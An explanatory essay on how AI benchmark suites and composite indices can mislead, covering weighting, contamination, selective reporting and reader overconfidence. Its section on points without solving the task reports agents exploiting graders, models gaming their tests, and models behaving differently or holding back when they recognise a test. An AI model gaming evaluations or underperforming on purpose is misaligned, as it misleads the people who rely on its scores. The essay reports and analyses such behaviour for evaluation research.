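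Both versions may have measured their own tasks accurately, since Astra and Sol could be equal on an older mix of tasks and far apart on longer, harder ones. Comparisons within a version remain sound as long as the publisher scores the older models again, as Artificial Analysis did with Sol. Comparisons across versions are less reliable, because version 5.0 removed four evaluations that had made up 35% of version 4.3.

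### How much the weights decide

The publisher has to decide how much physics problems should count relative to office projects, because nobody can derive the correct weights from the scores. Different weights can put a different model first.

Sha and Zhao tested this on the six benchmarks and 4,576 models of the second Open LLM Leaderboard, which weighted the benchmarks equally. They drew 10,000 sets of random weights. When every set was equally likely, the leader changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 models came first at least once. The rate fell to 12% when the weights stayed close to equal and rose to 63% when a few benchmarks usually dominated. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, the mathematics test.

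The choice of benchmarks can matter even more. When Sha and Zhao dropped MMLU-Pro, which ranks models almost exactly as BBH does, the leader fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. When they kept only the three benchmarks that overlapped least, five of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten.

These results matter more for identifying the best model than for ordering models roughly. Sha and Zhao measured the agreement between the rankings with and without MMLU-Pro at 0.946, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, which means about 97% of model pairs stayed in the same order. Even the ranking from the three least overlapping benchmarks kept about 92% of pairs in order. The 23 winners make up half a percent of the models, and 441st place is still in the top tenth. With thousands of models, many of them closely related, a new leader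 may be only trivially better than the old one.

Reweighting can't help when two benchmarks pull in opposite directions. Suppose the scores on two benchmarks are standardised, so that each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is ρ. Their sum has a variance of 2 + 2ρ and a covariance of 1 + ρ with each of them. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of the sum gives the correlation between the sum and either benchmark:

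correlation = (1 + ρ) / √(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Any other weighting tracks one benchmark better and the other worse, so this is the best a composite can do for both at once. Sha and Zhao prove this limit for composites of the two benchmarks, but it also applies to composites that include other tests.

Among the 188 models with detailed scores, the correlation between MATH and MuSR, the test of reasoning about stories, is −0.64. At that level, no composite could correlate above 0.42 with both tests, so no composite could be a strong guide to choosing models for both kinds of work. Across the whole leaderboard, the correlation is about 0.5, which raises the limit to 0.87.

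### A psychometric alternative to the average

Psychologists often score a test with a plain sum or average, but they also have methods that allow for differences between its parts. Federiakin (2025) applied such methods to both versions of the Hugging Face leaderboard in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*. Each version had six benchmarks, and the data covered 3,792 models on the first and 1,543 on the second. Federiakin fitted a statistical model in which one general factor drives all six scores, then allowed extra correlations between particular benchmarks where the factor alone didn't fit the data.

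One factor accounted for much of the variation in both versions, but it fitted poorly without the extra correlations. On the first version, models that did well on MMLU tended to do better on GSM8K than the factor predicted, probably because MMLU contains many mathematics and science questions. Models that did well on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, tended to do worse than predicted on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

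The method then gives each model a factor score, which relies most on the benchmarks most closely related to the factor. On the second version, after a correction for guessing, the factor accounts for about 94% of the variation in BBH scores but only 27% in MuSR scores. A plain average gives the two benchmarks equal weight. Factor scores are better if the rest of the variation in MuSR is noise, but they discard useful information if it reflects skill with long stories.

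When Federiakin replaced averages with factor scores on the first version, the best models stayed on top, but the order in the middle could change considerably. Many neighbouring models differed by no more than the error in their scores, so the leaderboard could not reliably rank them against each other. Federiakin warns that the statistical model for this version fitted badly, which makes the size of those errors uncertain.

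For the second version, the study reports a reliability of 0.58 for the raw scores and 0.79 after the correction for guessing, where 1 would mean no random error. Federiakin considers even the higher value too low for important decisions. But the formula behind these figures is for a plain sum of the six scores after a transformation, and in the raw data about four-fifths of the random error in that sum comes from MATH. The study's estimates imply that factor scores, which give MATH very little weight, have a reliability above 0.9.

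The higher figure still doesn't mean the factor scores measure ability that accurately, because the method treats whatever the benchmarks have in common as the factor. It can filter out an error that affects only MATH, but an error that lowers a model's score on all six benchmarks also lowers its factor score.

### What a point on an index means

A one-point gain on the Artificial Analysis index can come from solving four more physics problems, answering 100 more academic questions or completing 131 more business workflows. The publisher's weights, rather than a shared physical quantity, make these improvements count as equal.

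Even on one benchmark, equal increases in score may not reflect equal gains in ability. A programming test might have 80 tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and 20 that take between two hours and a week. A small improvement that lets a model complete the one-hour tasks could raise its score from 5% to 80%. A much larger improvement, from completing one-hour tasks to completing two-day tasks, might add only 15 points. A chart of the scores would show a sudden leap followed by stagnation, and both would result from the distribution of task difficulty.

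An index score also depends on what each benchmark counts. On the business workflows in AutomationBench-AA, Astra completed 68.5% of the objectives on average, with no credit for any workflow in which it broke a rule. It completed every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of the workflows. The index uses the higher figure, but the lower one is closer to what an employer would want to know before leaving the model unsupervised.

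On logistic scales such as Epoch AI's, each unit of ability instead multiplies the odds on a given benchmark by the same amount. The odds are the share right divided by the share wrong, so a score of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. On the benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, abilities of 140, 150, 160 and 170 correspond to scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The gains shrink from 23 to 15 to 7 percentage points, so progress that looks steady on the ability scale seems to slow down on the benchmark.

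This solves one problem but creates another, because near 0% and 100%, tiny differences in score become large differences in estimated ability. A rise from 0.5% to 2% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about four, as does a rise from 50% to 80%. Many models on the second Hugging Face leaderboard scored close to zero on MATH, which is why that benchmark contributed most of the noise in Federiakin's sum. Near 100%, a few errors in the answer key can have a similarly large effect.

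Which model ranks higher can depend on the scale used for averaging. Suppose model A scores 50% and 90% on two tests, and model B scores 60% and 82%. B has the higher average, 71% against 70%. But if an analyst converts the scores to log odds before averaging, A ranks higher, because the gap between 82% and 90% is larger on that scale than the gap between 50% and 60%.

Claims that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down are much harder to support than claims that one model is better than another. Federiakin scored the same models in three ways and plotted each set of scores against model size. The benefit of extra size levelled off most clearly in the factor scores corrected for guessing and least clearly in the leaderboard average. Federiakin took the levelling off as a sign that larger models were reaching a ceiling, but the average alone gives less reason to think so.

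Some measures have more natural units. METR's time horizons are in hours of skilled human work, and a company can count the money an AI agent earns. A familiar unit makes a figure easier to interpret but doesn't make it accurate. For example, METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270.

### What an index does better than a single test

The formula for shared errors also supports the case for indices. In the example, averaging 20 benchmarks instead of relying on one cuts the standard error from 5 points to 2.9. It would be odd to give up that improvement because somebody might overstate it. Averaging also limits the effect of an error in a single evaluation. If a faulty answer key takes 20 points off a model's score on HLE-Diamond, the Artificial Analysis index falls by two.

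An index can also outlast the tests in it. By September 2026, GPQA Diamond could hardly separate the leading models, and anyone relying on it alone would have had to start again with another test. Artificial Analysis replaced it in its index and continued ranking models. Epoch AI's method goes further by keeping the same scale as benchmarks are added and removed, which allowed Epoch AI to compare how long successive models had led since 2023. GPT-4 led the longest, for about a year, followed by OpenAI's o1, which led for just over three months. Few single benchmarks could have supported that comparison, because nearly all the models of 2023 would have scored close to zero on a test hard enough for the models of 2026.

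The continuity depends on models tested on both the old and new benchmarks. Federiakin recommends a similar technique from education, in which examiners keep some questions from one year to the next to put both years' results on one scale. Each time the scales are linked, some error is added. If every change of benchmarks shifts the scale by a random 2 units, four changes typically shift it by about 4. An error of that size wouldn't reverse the order of two models 40 units apart, but it could make 10 units of progress look like 6 or 14, and so make a steady trend appear to slow down or speed up.

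## Leaked answers, exploited graders and selected results

High benchmark scores attract customers and investors, so AI developers have a reason to raise scores as well as ability. The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in monetary policy, where a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control the economy. People now state Goodhart's law more generally: a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

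A school vocabulary test shows why. Pupils who read a lot tend to know more words, so test scores are a fair guide to how much pupils read. If the school starts giving prizes for high scores, some pupils will memorise word lists instead. The scores will still reflect how many words the pupils know, but they will be a worse guide to how much they read.

Published AI scores can rise faster than ability when a model has seen the answers during training, when it earns points without doing the task, or when its developer publishes only the best of many results. Each of these problems can inflate scores on many benchmarks at once, and averaging the scores can't remove an error that the benchmarks share.

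### How answers reach the training data

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, can happen without dishonesty. Researchers publish their items so that others can check them, people discuss the items online, and developers collect those pages as training text. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) note in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that leading AI conferences usually publish a paper five or six months after the submission deadline. Items can leak after a benchmark is created but before developers first use it.

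Some benchmarks use items that were already public. SWE-bench Verified takes its bugs from open-source projects, so a model can learn the official fixes from the projects' code and release notes without seeing the benchmark.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's items unaided, and a fifth of the items have leaked. If the model remembers every leaked answer, it scores 100% on those items and 60% on the rest, for a total of 68%. In general:

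gain = share of items leaked × share of leaked answers remembered × share of items the model would otherwise fail

If a fifth of a benchmark's answers leak and two models memorize them, a model that could otherwise solve 60% of the items scores 68%, and one that could solve 90% scores 92%. Contamination therefore tends to help weak models more and narrow the gap between them and strong ones, in this case from 30 points to 24. If the same share of items leaked from all 20 benchmarks in a suite, the weaker model's average would still be 8 points too high.

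OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified provides direct evidence of leaks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem over 15 turns. GPT-5 was given the problem and the official fix, and could adapt its questions as it went. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

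All three models reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some of the problems. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini produced details of the description and the fix with the correct line numbers.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model could reproduce or measure how much this exposure raised their scores. Its conclusion that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark is still plausible, because GPT-5.2 had solved problems that should have been almost impossible. The Decoder suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make its rivals look better, but OpenAI's own model showed the same signs of contamination.

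Remembering public code can also be useful, since a model that has memorized the code of the web framework Django may well be better at repairing it. But the benchmark score misleads someone who expects the model to do equally well on a company's private code, which was not in its training data.

### Fresh and rewritten items

A model that scores lower on new test items than on equally hard old ones may have been trained on leaked answers. An early test of this kind used GSM1k, which researchers wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K. Some models did clearly worse on GSM1k, but the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both. Those models are now out of date, so the result doesn't show how much contamination affects today's models.

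A control model, whose training ended before either set existed, can show whether the new items are harder:

| Model | Old items | New items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control model | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| Recent model | 90% | 78% | 12 points |

The control model can't have seen either set, so its drop of about 4 points is probably due to the new items being harder. If the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores equally, the remaining 8 points of the recent model's drop would be due to its exposure to the old items.

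Small benchmarks make this check unreliable. With 1,000 items in each set, the 8-point estimate would have a standard error of about 2.6 points if the four scores varied independently. With 200 items, roughly the size of GPQA Diamond, the standard error would be 5.9 points, and the evaluator could not rule out chance.

Rewriting old items takes less work than writing new ones. An evaluator can change the names and numbers in a word problem, or reorder the options in a multiple-choice question. A model that had only memorised the answer "40" or "C" would then fail. But a model trained on thousands of similar problems would probably pass, because rewriting usually leaves the type of problem unchanged.

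### Practising for the test

A developer can train a model on material that resembles a test without using any of the test's items. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* with data from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They fine-tuned models with a fixed training budget and varied the share of training data that came from the Arena.

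"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The models showed little benefit on other tasks, as Goodhart's law would predict.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions marked by a language model, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much in the Arena's own ranking. That objection is fair, but the finding still matters for automated suites because ArenaHard is itself an automated benchmark.

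A company whose models appear often in the Arena can collect more of its users' prompts as practice material. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined.

### Points without solving the task

Agents can sometimes earn points without doing the work a benchmark is meant to test. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built to look for weaknesses in benchmarks. The agent scored at or near 100% on seven of eight influential agent benchmarks and 73% on the eighth, without solving any tasks.

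The result shows that a high score on these eight benchmarks doesn't prove that a model solved the tasks. The researchers set out to exploit the benchmarks, so this isn't evidence that any published score came about this way. The result also supports the first premise of the case against suites, that the scores share flaws, because all eight benchmarks were vulnerable. A dashboard listing all eight could have shown excellent results for an agent that had solved none of the tasks.

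Ordinary models try to cheat too. Buntz recounts that in 2025 METR found OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gaming their tests, with the rate reaching 100% of attempts on certain research tasks. *The Automated Understudy*, an essay about AI benchmarks, quotes a July 2026 statement by the UK's AI Security Institute that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. The institute warned that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. But attempts may fail, or evaluators may catch them and mark them as failures, so the statement alone doesn't show how inflated published scores are.

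A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. It might notice that the prompts are tidier than real requests, or that they describe situations that rarely arise at work. A model that is more careful when tested will look safer than it is in use, while one that holds back will look less capable. Evaluators can count how often a model remarks that a scenario seems artificial, but this would miss any tests it recognised without saying so. If many benchmarks in a suite look artificial in the same way, this could distort all of their scores.

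### The best of ten

Choosing the best of several variants of a model can inflate a score, just as choosing the best of several setups can, even if no answers leak and no model exploits the grader. If a developer trains ten equally good variants, tests them all and publishes the highest score, only chance separates that score from the other nine.

If the chance errors follow a bell curve, any one score has a 93.3% probability of being less than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The probability that all ten are below that level is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. The best of the ten is therefore as likely as not to exceed it. The expected value of the best score is slightly higher, because very lucky results pull it up:

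expected best = ∫ x × 10 × φ(x) × Φ(x)⁹ dx = 1.54 standard deviations

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a score falls below x. The formula adds up the cases in which one of the ten variants scores x and the other nine score less.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected lead of the best score over the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations |
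| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

A developer that chooses the variant with the best average over 20 benchmarks gains less from luck than one that uses a single benchmark. If chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 3 points and the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.67 points, and the chosen variant's average will be about 1 point too high. Each of its 20 scores is also expected to be about 1 point too high.

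### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues found that some developers could test model variants in the Arena under false names and did not have to publish the scores of those they rejected. The study covered 2 million Arena votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Meta had 27 private variants in the Arena in a single month before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025.

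Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and has its own models in the Arena. They disclose this and say their experience as participants prompted the study.

Researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to LMArena to see how much chance alone could affect the scores. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected that the error ranges overlapped, so the difference was only statistical noise. The published ranges are about ±21 points. If they are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer could still benefit from this noise by publishing only the higher score, which in this case would have ranked the model four places higher.

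The two sides disagreed much more about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which testing more variants raised the expected best score. The paper's summary of the simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena replied that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

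Part of the disagreement comes from not separating real differences between variants from luck. Suppose ten variants differ in their true appeal to voters by a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds error with the same standard deviation. The best score will be about 22 points above the variants' average. Half of that lead is luck, which new votes will gradually remove, leaving a real lead of about 11 points.

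LMArena regards the real half as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. It also says that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

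Willison, a blogger, was disappointed that the Arena's first response on social media didn't address the central complaint, that a company could test dozens of variants and hide all but the best. The Arena later promised provisional scores, which partly addresses the complaint because new votes would show if the chosen variant had scored well by luck. But readers still wouldn't learn how many variants the company had rejected.

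Fixed benchmarks reuse the same questions instead of collecting new votes, so a variant that happened to do well on those questions keeps its advantage even if the developer reruns the test.

### How much hidden testing a lead can survive

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tested. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates the largest number a developer could have tested with its published lead still statistically convincing.

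Analysts can check whether a model's lead over a competitor might be due to chance by dividing the lead by its standard error. If the developer tested only one model, a lead of 1.64 standard errors is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If it tested 27 variants whose leads varied independently, the threshold rises to about 2.9, because with more variants it is more likely that at least one gets a large lead by chance.

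Real variants of the same model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which reduces the role of luck. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants have the same effect as 5 to 19 independent ones, which puts the threshold between about 2.3 and 2.8. If all 27 gave identical answers, selecting among them would make no difference.

The way a leaderboard combines its benchmarks also matters. Yang and Chen examined five variants of a small Qwen model on MMLU and on GSM8K, which has less than a tenth as many questions. The correlation between variants was about 0.90 across all the individual questions, but only 0.46 for the equally weighted average of the two benchmarks. Because GSM8K is shorter, it caused 91% of the chance variation in that average. A developer that picked the variant with the best average would mostly be picking the one that had been lucky on GSM8K.

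This estimate depends on what counts as a new test. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of individual questions, the correlation for the average rose to 0.92. An evaluator interested in how models would do on new subjects would therefore reach a different conclusion from one interested only in new questions in the same subjects.

Yang and Chen then checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and only three leads passed the threshold that applies when a developer has tested just one model. The other 391 were already too small to rule out chance, so hidden testing made no difference to the conclusion. One of the three leads that passed, that of the third-placed model, would no longer pass if its developer had tested three or more variants. A lead of 3.01 standard errors on the leaderboard's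 second version still passed after every correction they show for it.

This agrees with Federiakin's finding that the leaderboard could not reliably rank many neighbouring models, although a model near the top can still be clearly better than one near the bottom.

### Choosing which benchmarks to announce

A developer can also choose which benchmarks to report. Suppose two models are equally good, and each of 20 benchmarks is equally likely to favour either. The first model's developer can expect about ten wins. If it reports only those ten, readers see ten wins out of ten. If it had named the ten benchmarks in advance, the chance of winning them all would have been 1 in 1,024. Readers who assume it did name them in advance will be far too confident that its model is better, and each extra win reported will make them more overconfident.

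Baack and colleagues collected 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. The most popular, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases. A reader comparing two companies' announcements would often find few benchmarks in common.

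This fragmentation lets developers choose benchmarks that favour their models, but it doesn't prove that they did. A benchmark may appear only once because it is new or because it tests a specialised model. Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks they used on their own models, so these can account for at most a quarter of the 146. Baack and colleagues also left out the longer technical documents that accompany many releases. To show that developers hid bad results, someone would need the full list of tests each company ran.

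Developers also differ in what they claim a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that featured it presented it as one. Some presented it as a test of reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader who saw the test presented as a measure of two different abilities could count the same evidence twice.

Independent publishers such as Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI decide which tests count in their indices, so a developer can't drop one because its model did badly. The developer can still run the same public tests itself before choosing which variant to release.

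### When the suite guides training

Developers run benchmarks both during and after training. They can use the results to decide what data to add, which version of a model to keep and when to stop. A released model may therefore score well partly because its developer would have kept changing it until it did.

Suppose half of all models are good enough for a job, and a suite passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest. A model that passes on its first attempt then has a 90% probability of being good enough.

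Now suppose the developer keeps making small changes and retesting until a version passes, up to a total of ten tests. If the changes affect the score only by chance, a model that is good enough is almost certain to pass eventually. A model that isn't good enough has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing at least once. A model that passes now has only a 61% chance of being good enough, although its published score could be the same as if it had been tested once.

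Adding more benchmarks doesn't solve the problem if the developer uses all of them to make decisions. One benchmark that nobody consulted during training can be stronger evidence than 20 that guided it. But it loses that advantage if the model fails it and the developer goes back to fix the failure, because the benchmark has then begun to guide training too.

The calculation assumes that the developer's changes raise the score only by chance. In practice, many changes also improve the model, but you can't tell from the score which kind of change the developer made.

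### When chasing a test brings real progress

Someone who practises for a driving test usually becomes a better driver. Similarly, a developer that tries to raise a model's programming score may collect better data and improve the model's ability to find bugs. Goodhart's law describes a risk of using a measure as a target, but higher scores may still come from greater ability.

The history of machine learning supports this defence. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how an eight-layer neural network beat other methods by a wide margin on ImageNet in 2012, which helped start the rise of deep learning. Moritz Hardt, the subject of the article, has studied both the faults of benchmarks and why they have driven progress anyway, and he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". *Benchmarking Culture*, a machine-learning researcher's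 summary of a conference talk, likewise argues that the field thrives on shared data and common tasks.

That record is good evidence that competing on tests can produce better methods. It doesn't show how much of a particular model's latest gain is real, which requires other evidence:

| Check | If ability improved | If only the score improved |
|---|---|---|
| New items of the same kind and difficulty | Most of the gain remains | The gain shrinks if it came from remembered answers |
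| A different kind of test of the same ability | The score rises there too | The score hardly changes |
| New items or votes for the chosen variant | The lead remains | The lead shrinks if it came from luck |
| Records of successful attempts | The model did the task | The model earned points in some other way |

The first two checks can give different results. Suppose a model gains 20 points on an old programming test, 15 on new items of the same kind and 5 on a different programming test, and a point means about the same on each. About 5 points of the original gain came from the particular items, another 10 came from skill at that type of test, and the remaining 5 carried over to the different test. Someone using the model for jobs just like those in the original test can count on about 15 points, while someone who wants to use it more broadly has evidence for only 5.

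Rising scores on SWE-Bench Pro show how hard it is to separate remembered answers, practice on similar tasks and broader programming ability. OpenAI reports that the best score on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When OpenAI checked for leaks in February 2026, it found far fewer than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete official fix. Remembered answers are therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise up to that point. The check doesn't cover models released later, and it can't distinguish broader ability from heavy practice on similar tasks. Testing the same models on bugs fixed only after their training ended would help show how much of the 57-point gain carries over to new work.

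## How readers turn scores into beliefs

The case against large suites depends on readers' confidence growing faster than their accuracy as they see more scores. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1960s, but using case histories, horse races, ball games and company accounts instead of benchmarks.

### Confidence as information accumulates

Oskamp (1965), in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, had 32 judges read the life story of a real man, under the pseudonym Joseph Kidd, in four instalments. Eight judges were clinical psychologists and the rest were psychology students. The instalments started with a few basic facts and ended with Kidd's life up to the age of 29. After each one, the judges answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

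| Instalments read | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 33.2% | 7.2 points |
| 2 | 23.0% | 39.2% | 16.2 points |
| 3 | 28.4% | 46.0% | 17.6 points |
| 4 | 27.8% | 52.8% | 25.0 points |

Each question had five options, so guessing would have scored 20%. The judges' accuracy hardly improved after their first attempt, but their confidence rose by almost 20 points. They also changed fewer answers as they read on, perhaps because they interpreted the new facts to fit what they already believed. However, they answered the same questions four times, and repetition alone could explain part of the rise in confidence.

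The psychologist Paul Slovic asked eight horse-racing handicappers to predict the results of 40 races, using first the five variables they considered most useful, then their top 10, 20 and 40. With more variables, their average accuracy stayed the same (three got worse, two improved and three did not change), but all eight grew steadily more confident. The first five variables had probably given them most of the information they could use.

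*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which people's confidence increased more than their accuracy as they received more information. In one, experts on college football predicted the outcomes of games (The Health Care Blog, *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*, 2011). Tsai and colleagues suggest that people can use only a limited amount of information effectively and don't allow for this when they judge how sure to be. Someone reading a benchmark dashboard with 30 columns could likewise gain more confidence than accuracy, even if every column contains something useful.

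Extra information can also make people less accurate. In four experiments, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (*The illusion of knowledge*, 2007) found that knowing the teams' names made sports fans more confident in their predictions but less accurate. When the fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped. A famous company's name beside a model's scores might have a similar effect.

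In a laboratory market, novice investors saw accounting figures for 24 firms, predicted how profitable each firm would be and traded on their predictions. For some firms they also saw extra figures with almost no predictive value, and these made them more confident and led them to trade more aggressively. The experimenter calculated that this lowered their expected wealth, although the loss was not statistically significant at the prices they actually paid. Of all these experiments, this one is the most like a dashboard full of redundant benchmarks, because the extra figures added little useful information.

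More information doesn't always raise confidence faster than accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) followed thousands of people who forecast political events over three years. Their confidence rose at about the same rate as their accuracy as information came in, and they were only slightly overconfident overall. But they made many forecasts and could see how these turned out, and some had training. Someone who picks a model from a dashboard seldom finds out how the other models would have done.

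How researchers ask about confidence also affects the result. In a 1986 experiment, people estimated quantities and gave ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the right answer. With more information, they gave wider ranges and better estimates, so their overconfidence fell, but their ranges were still too narrow on the whole. Moore and Healy report in *Trouble With Overconfidence* that 90% ranges typically contain the right answer less than half the time. People can therefore be much too confident even before they see a long list of figures.

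*The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* discusses failing to search for enough information as a source of prediction errors. A reader who stops after one impressive score may be more overconfident than one who reads all 30 scores.

### Scores that agree

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, found that people are more confident in their predictions when the information they have is consistent. For example, people are more confident predicting a student's final grades when the first-year marks were all Bs than when they were a mix of As and Cs.

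In one experiment, people predicted students' grades from pairs of aptitude tests. The researchers told them that all the tests predicted grades equally well. The scores were closely correlated in one pair and unrelated in the other. People felt more confident about predictions from the correlated pair, although the unrelated pair allows more accurate ones.

The reason is that a test adds less when it overlaps with one the reader has already seen. Suppose each test has a correlation of v with grades, and the two tests have a correlation of ρ with each other. The sum of the two standardised scores then has this correlation with grades:

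correlation with grades = v × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

If each test's correlation with grades, v, is 0.5, the combined score from two unrelated tests has a correlation of 0.71 with grades. If the two tests have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, that figure is only 0.53, hardly better than for one test. Yet a student's two scores differ by an average of only 0.5 standard deviations in the correlated pair, compared with 1.1 in the unrelated pair. The correlated pair looks more convincing because its scores agree more closely, even though it is less informative.

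The benchmarks in a suite often overlap too, so a strong model tends to score high across the dashboard. If readers respond as Kahneman and Tversky's participants did, they will be most confident when the scores agree because of this overlap. The novice investors also became more confident when their accounting figures agreed. In an earlier experiment, agreement had no such effect, possibly because participants didn't notice it. Dashboard readers are more likely to notice it, since the scores appear side by side.

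Agreement between tests can still be good evidence. If a model does well on a coding test, a legal exam and a set of office tasks that different groups wrote and marked in different ways, a reader has reason to be more confident than if it had done well on only one.

### Knowing the scores without understanding the model

People also overrate how well they understand things. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale and used it to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings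 fell once they had tried to explain how something worked.

The effect was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). A benchmark score is a fact, so readers may be fairly good at judging whether they know it. They could be much worse at judging whether they know why the model got that score and which tasks it would fail.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that the illusion arises partly because people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. Similarly, a manager who has read that a model fixes 80% of the bugs in a benchmark might feel that they understand its programming ability, but they would realize they don't if they had to describe the bugs it failed to fix.

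Later experiments raise doubts about how the illusion works. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one of them and rate all six again. Across three experiments, people also lowered their ratings of things they had not explained. For example, trying to explain a zipper made them less sure that they knew how snow forms. They can't have discovered gaps in their knowledge of snow by writing about zippers, so part of the effect may be a general loss of confidence.

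In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson also found that the effect spread to devices people had not explained and partly lasted for a week. Wilson points out that in two of the experiments by Meyers and colleagues, participants who didn't write an explanation also lowered their ratings, although by less. Some of the fall may therefore come from rating the same thing twice.

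Attempts to change political opinions by exposing the illusion have had mixed results. One study found that people took less extreme positions on policies after trying to explain them in detail, but Humiston's *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* reports that researchers have not been able to replicate this consistently.

These experiments compare people before and after they explain something. They don't vary how much information people have, so they can't show that 30 benchmarks produce a greater illusion than three. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up. A reader with a dashboard bookmarked could therefore feel well informed about a model without having studied its scores.

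Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, extend these ideas to scientists who use AI tools. They warn that these scientists could produce more research while understanding less, and they describe three illusions. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. They may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tools. They may also regard the tools as objective when the tools' data and design reflect particular points of view.

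Benchmark suites can create an illusion similar to the one about hypotheses. A dashboard with 40 benchmarks can look like a survey of everything a model does, although nearly all the tests cover tasks that software can score. Work that is hard to score automatically, such as calming an angry customer over several weeks, may not appear at all, and readers can't see from the table that it is missing.

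Messeri and Crockett drew partly on experiments such as Rozenblit and Keil's, but their claim that AI tools will cause these illusions among scientists is conceptual. They did not compare the understanding of scientists who used AI tools with that of scientists who didn't. They also wrote about AI as a research tool, so applying their argument to readers of benchmark scores extends it.

Other claims about illusions in science are also mostly conceptual. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that because ordinary people overestimate how well they understand things, scientists probably do too. *The Flatland Fallacy* argues that psychologists can get a false feeling of understanding from explanations with too few dimensions. A reader could get the same feeling from an index that reduces an AI model to one number.

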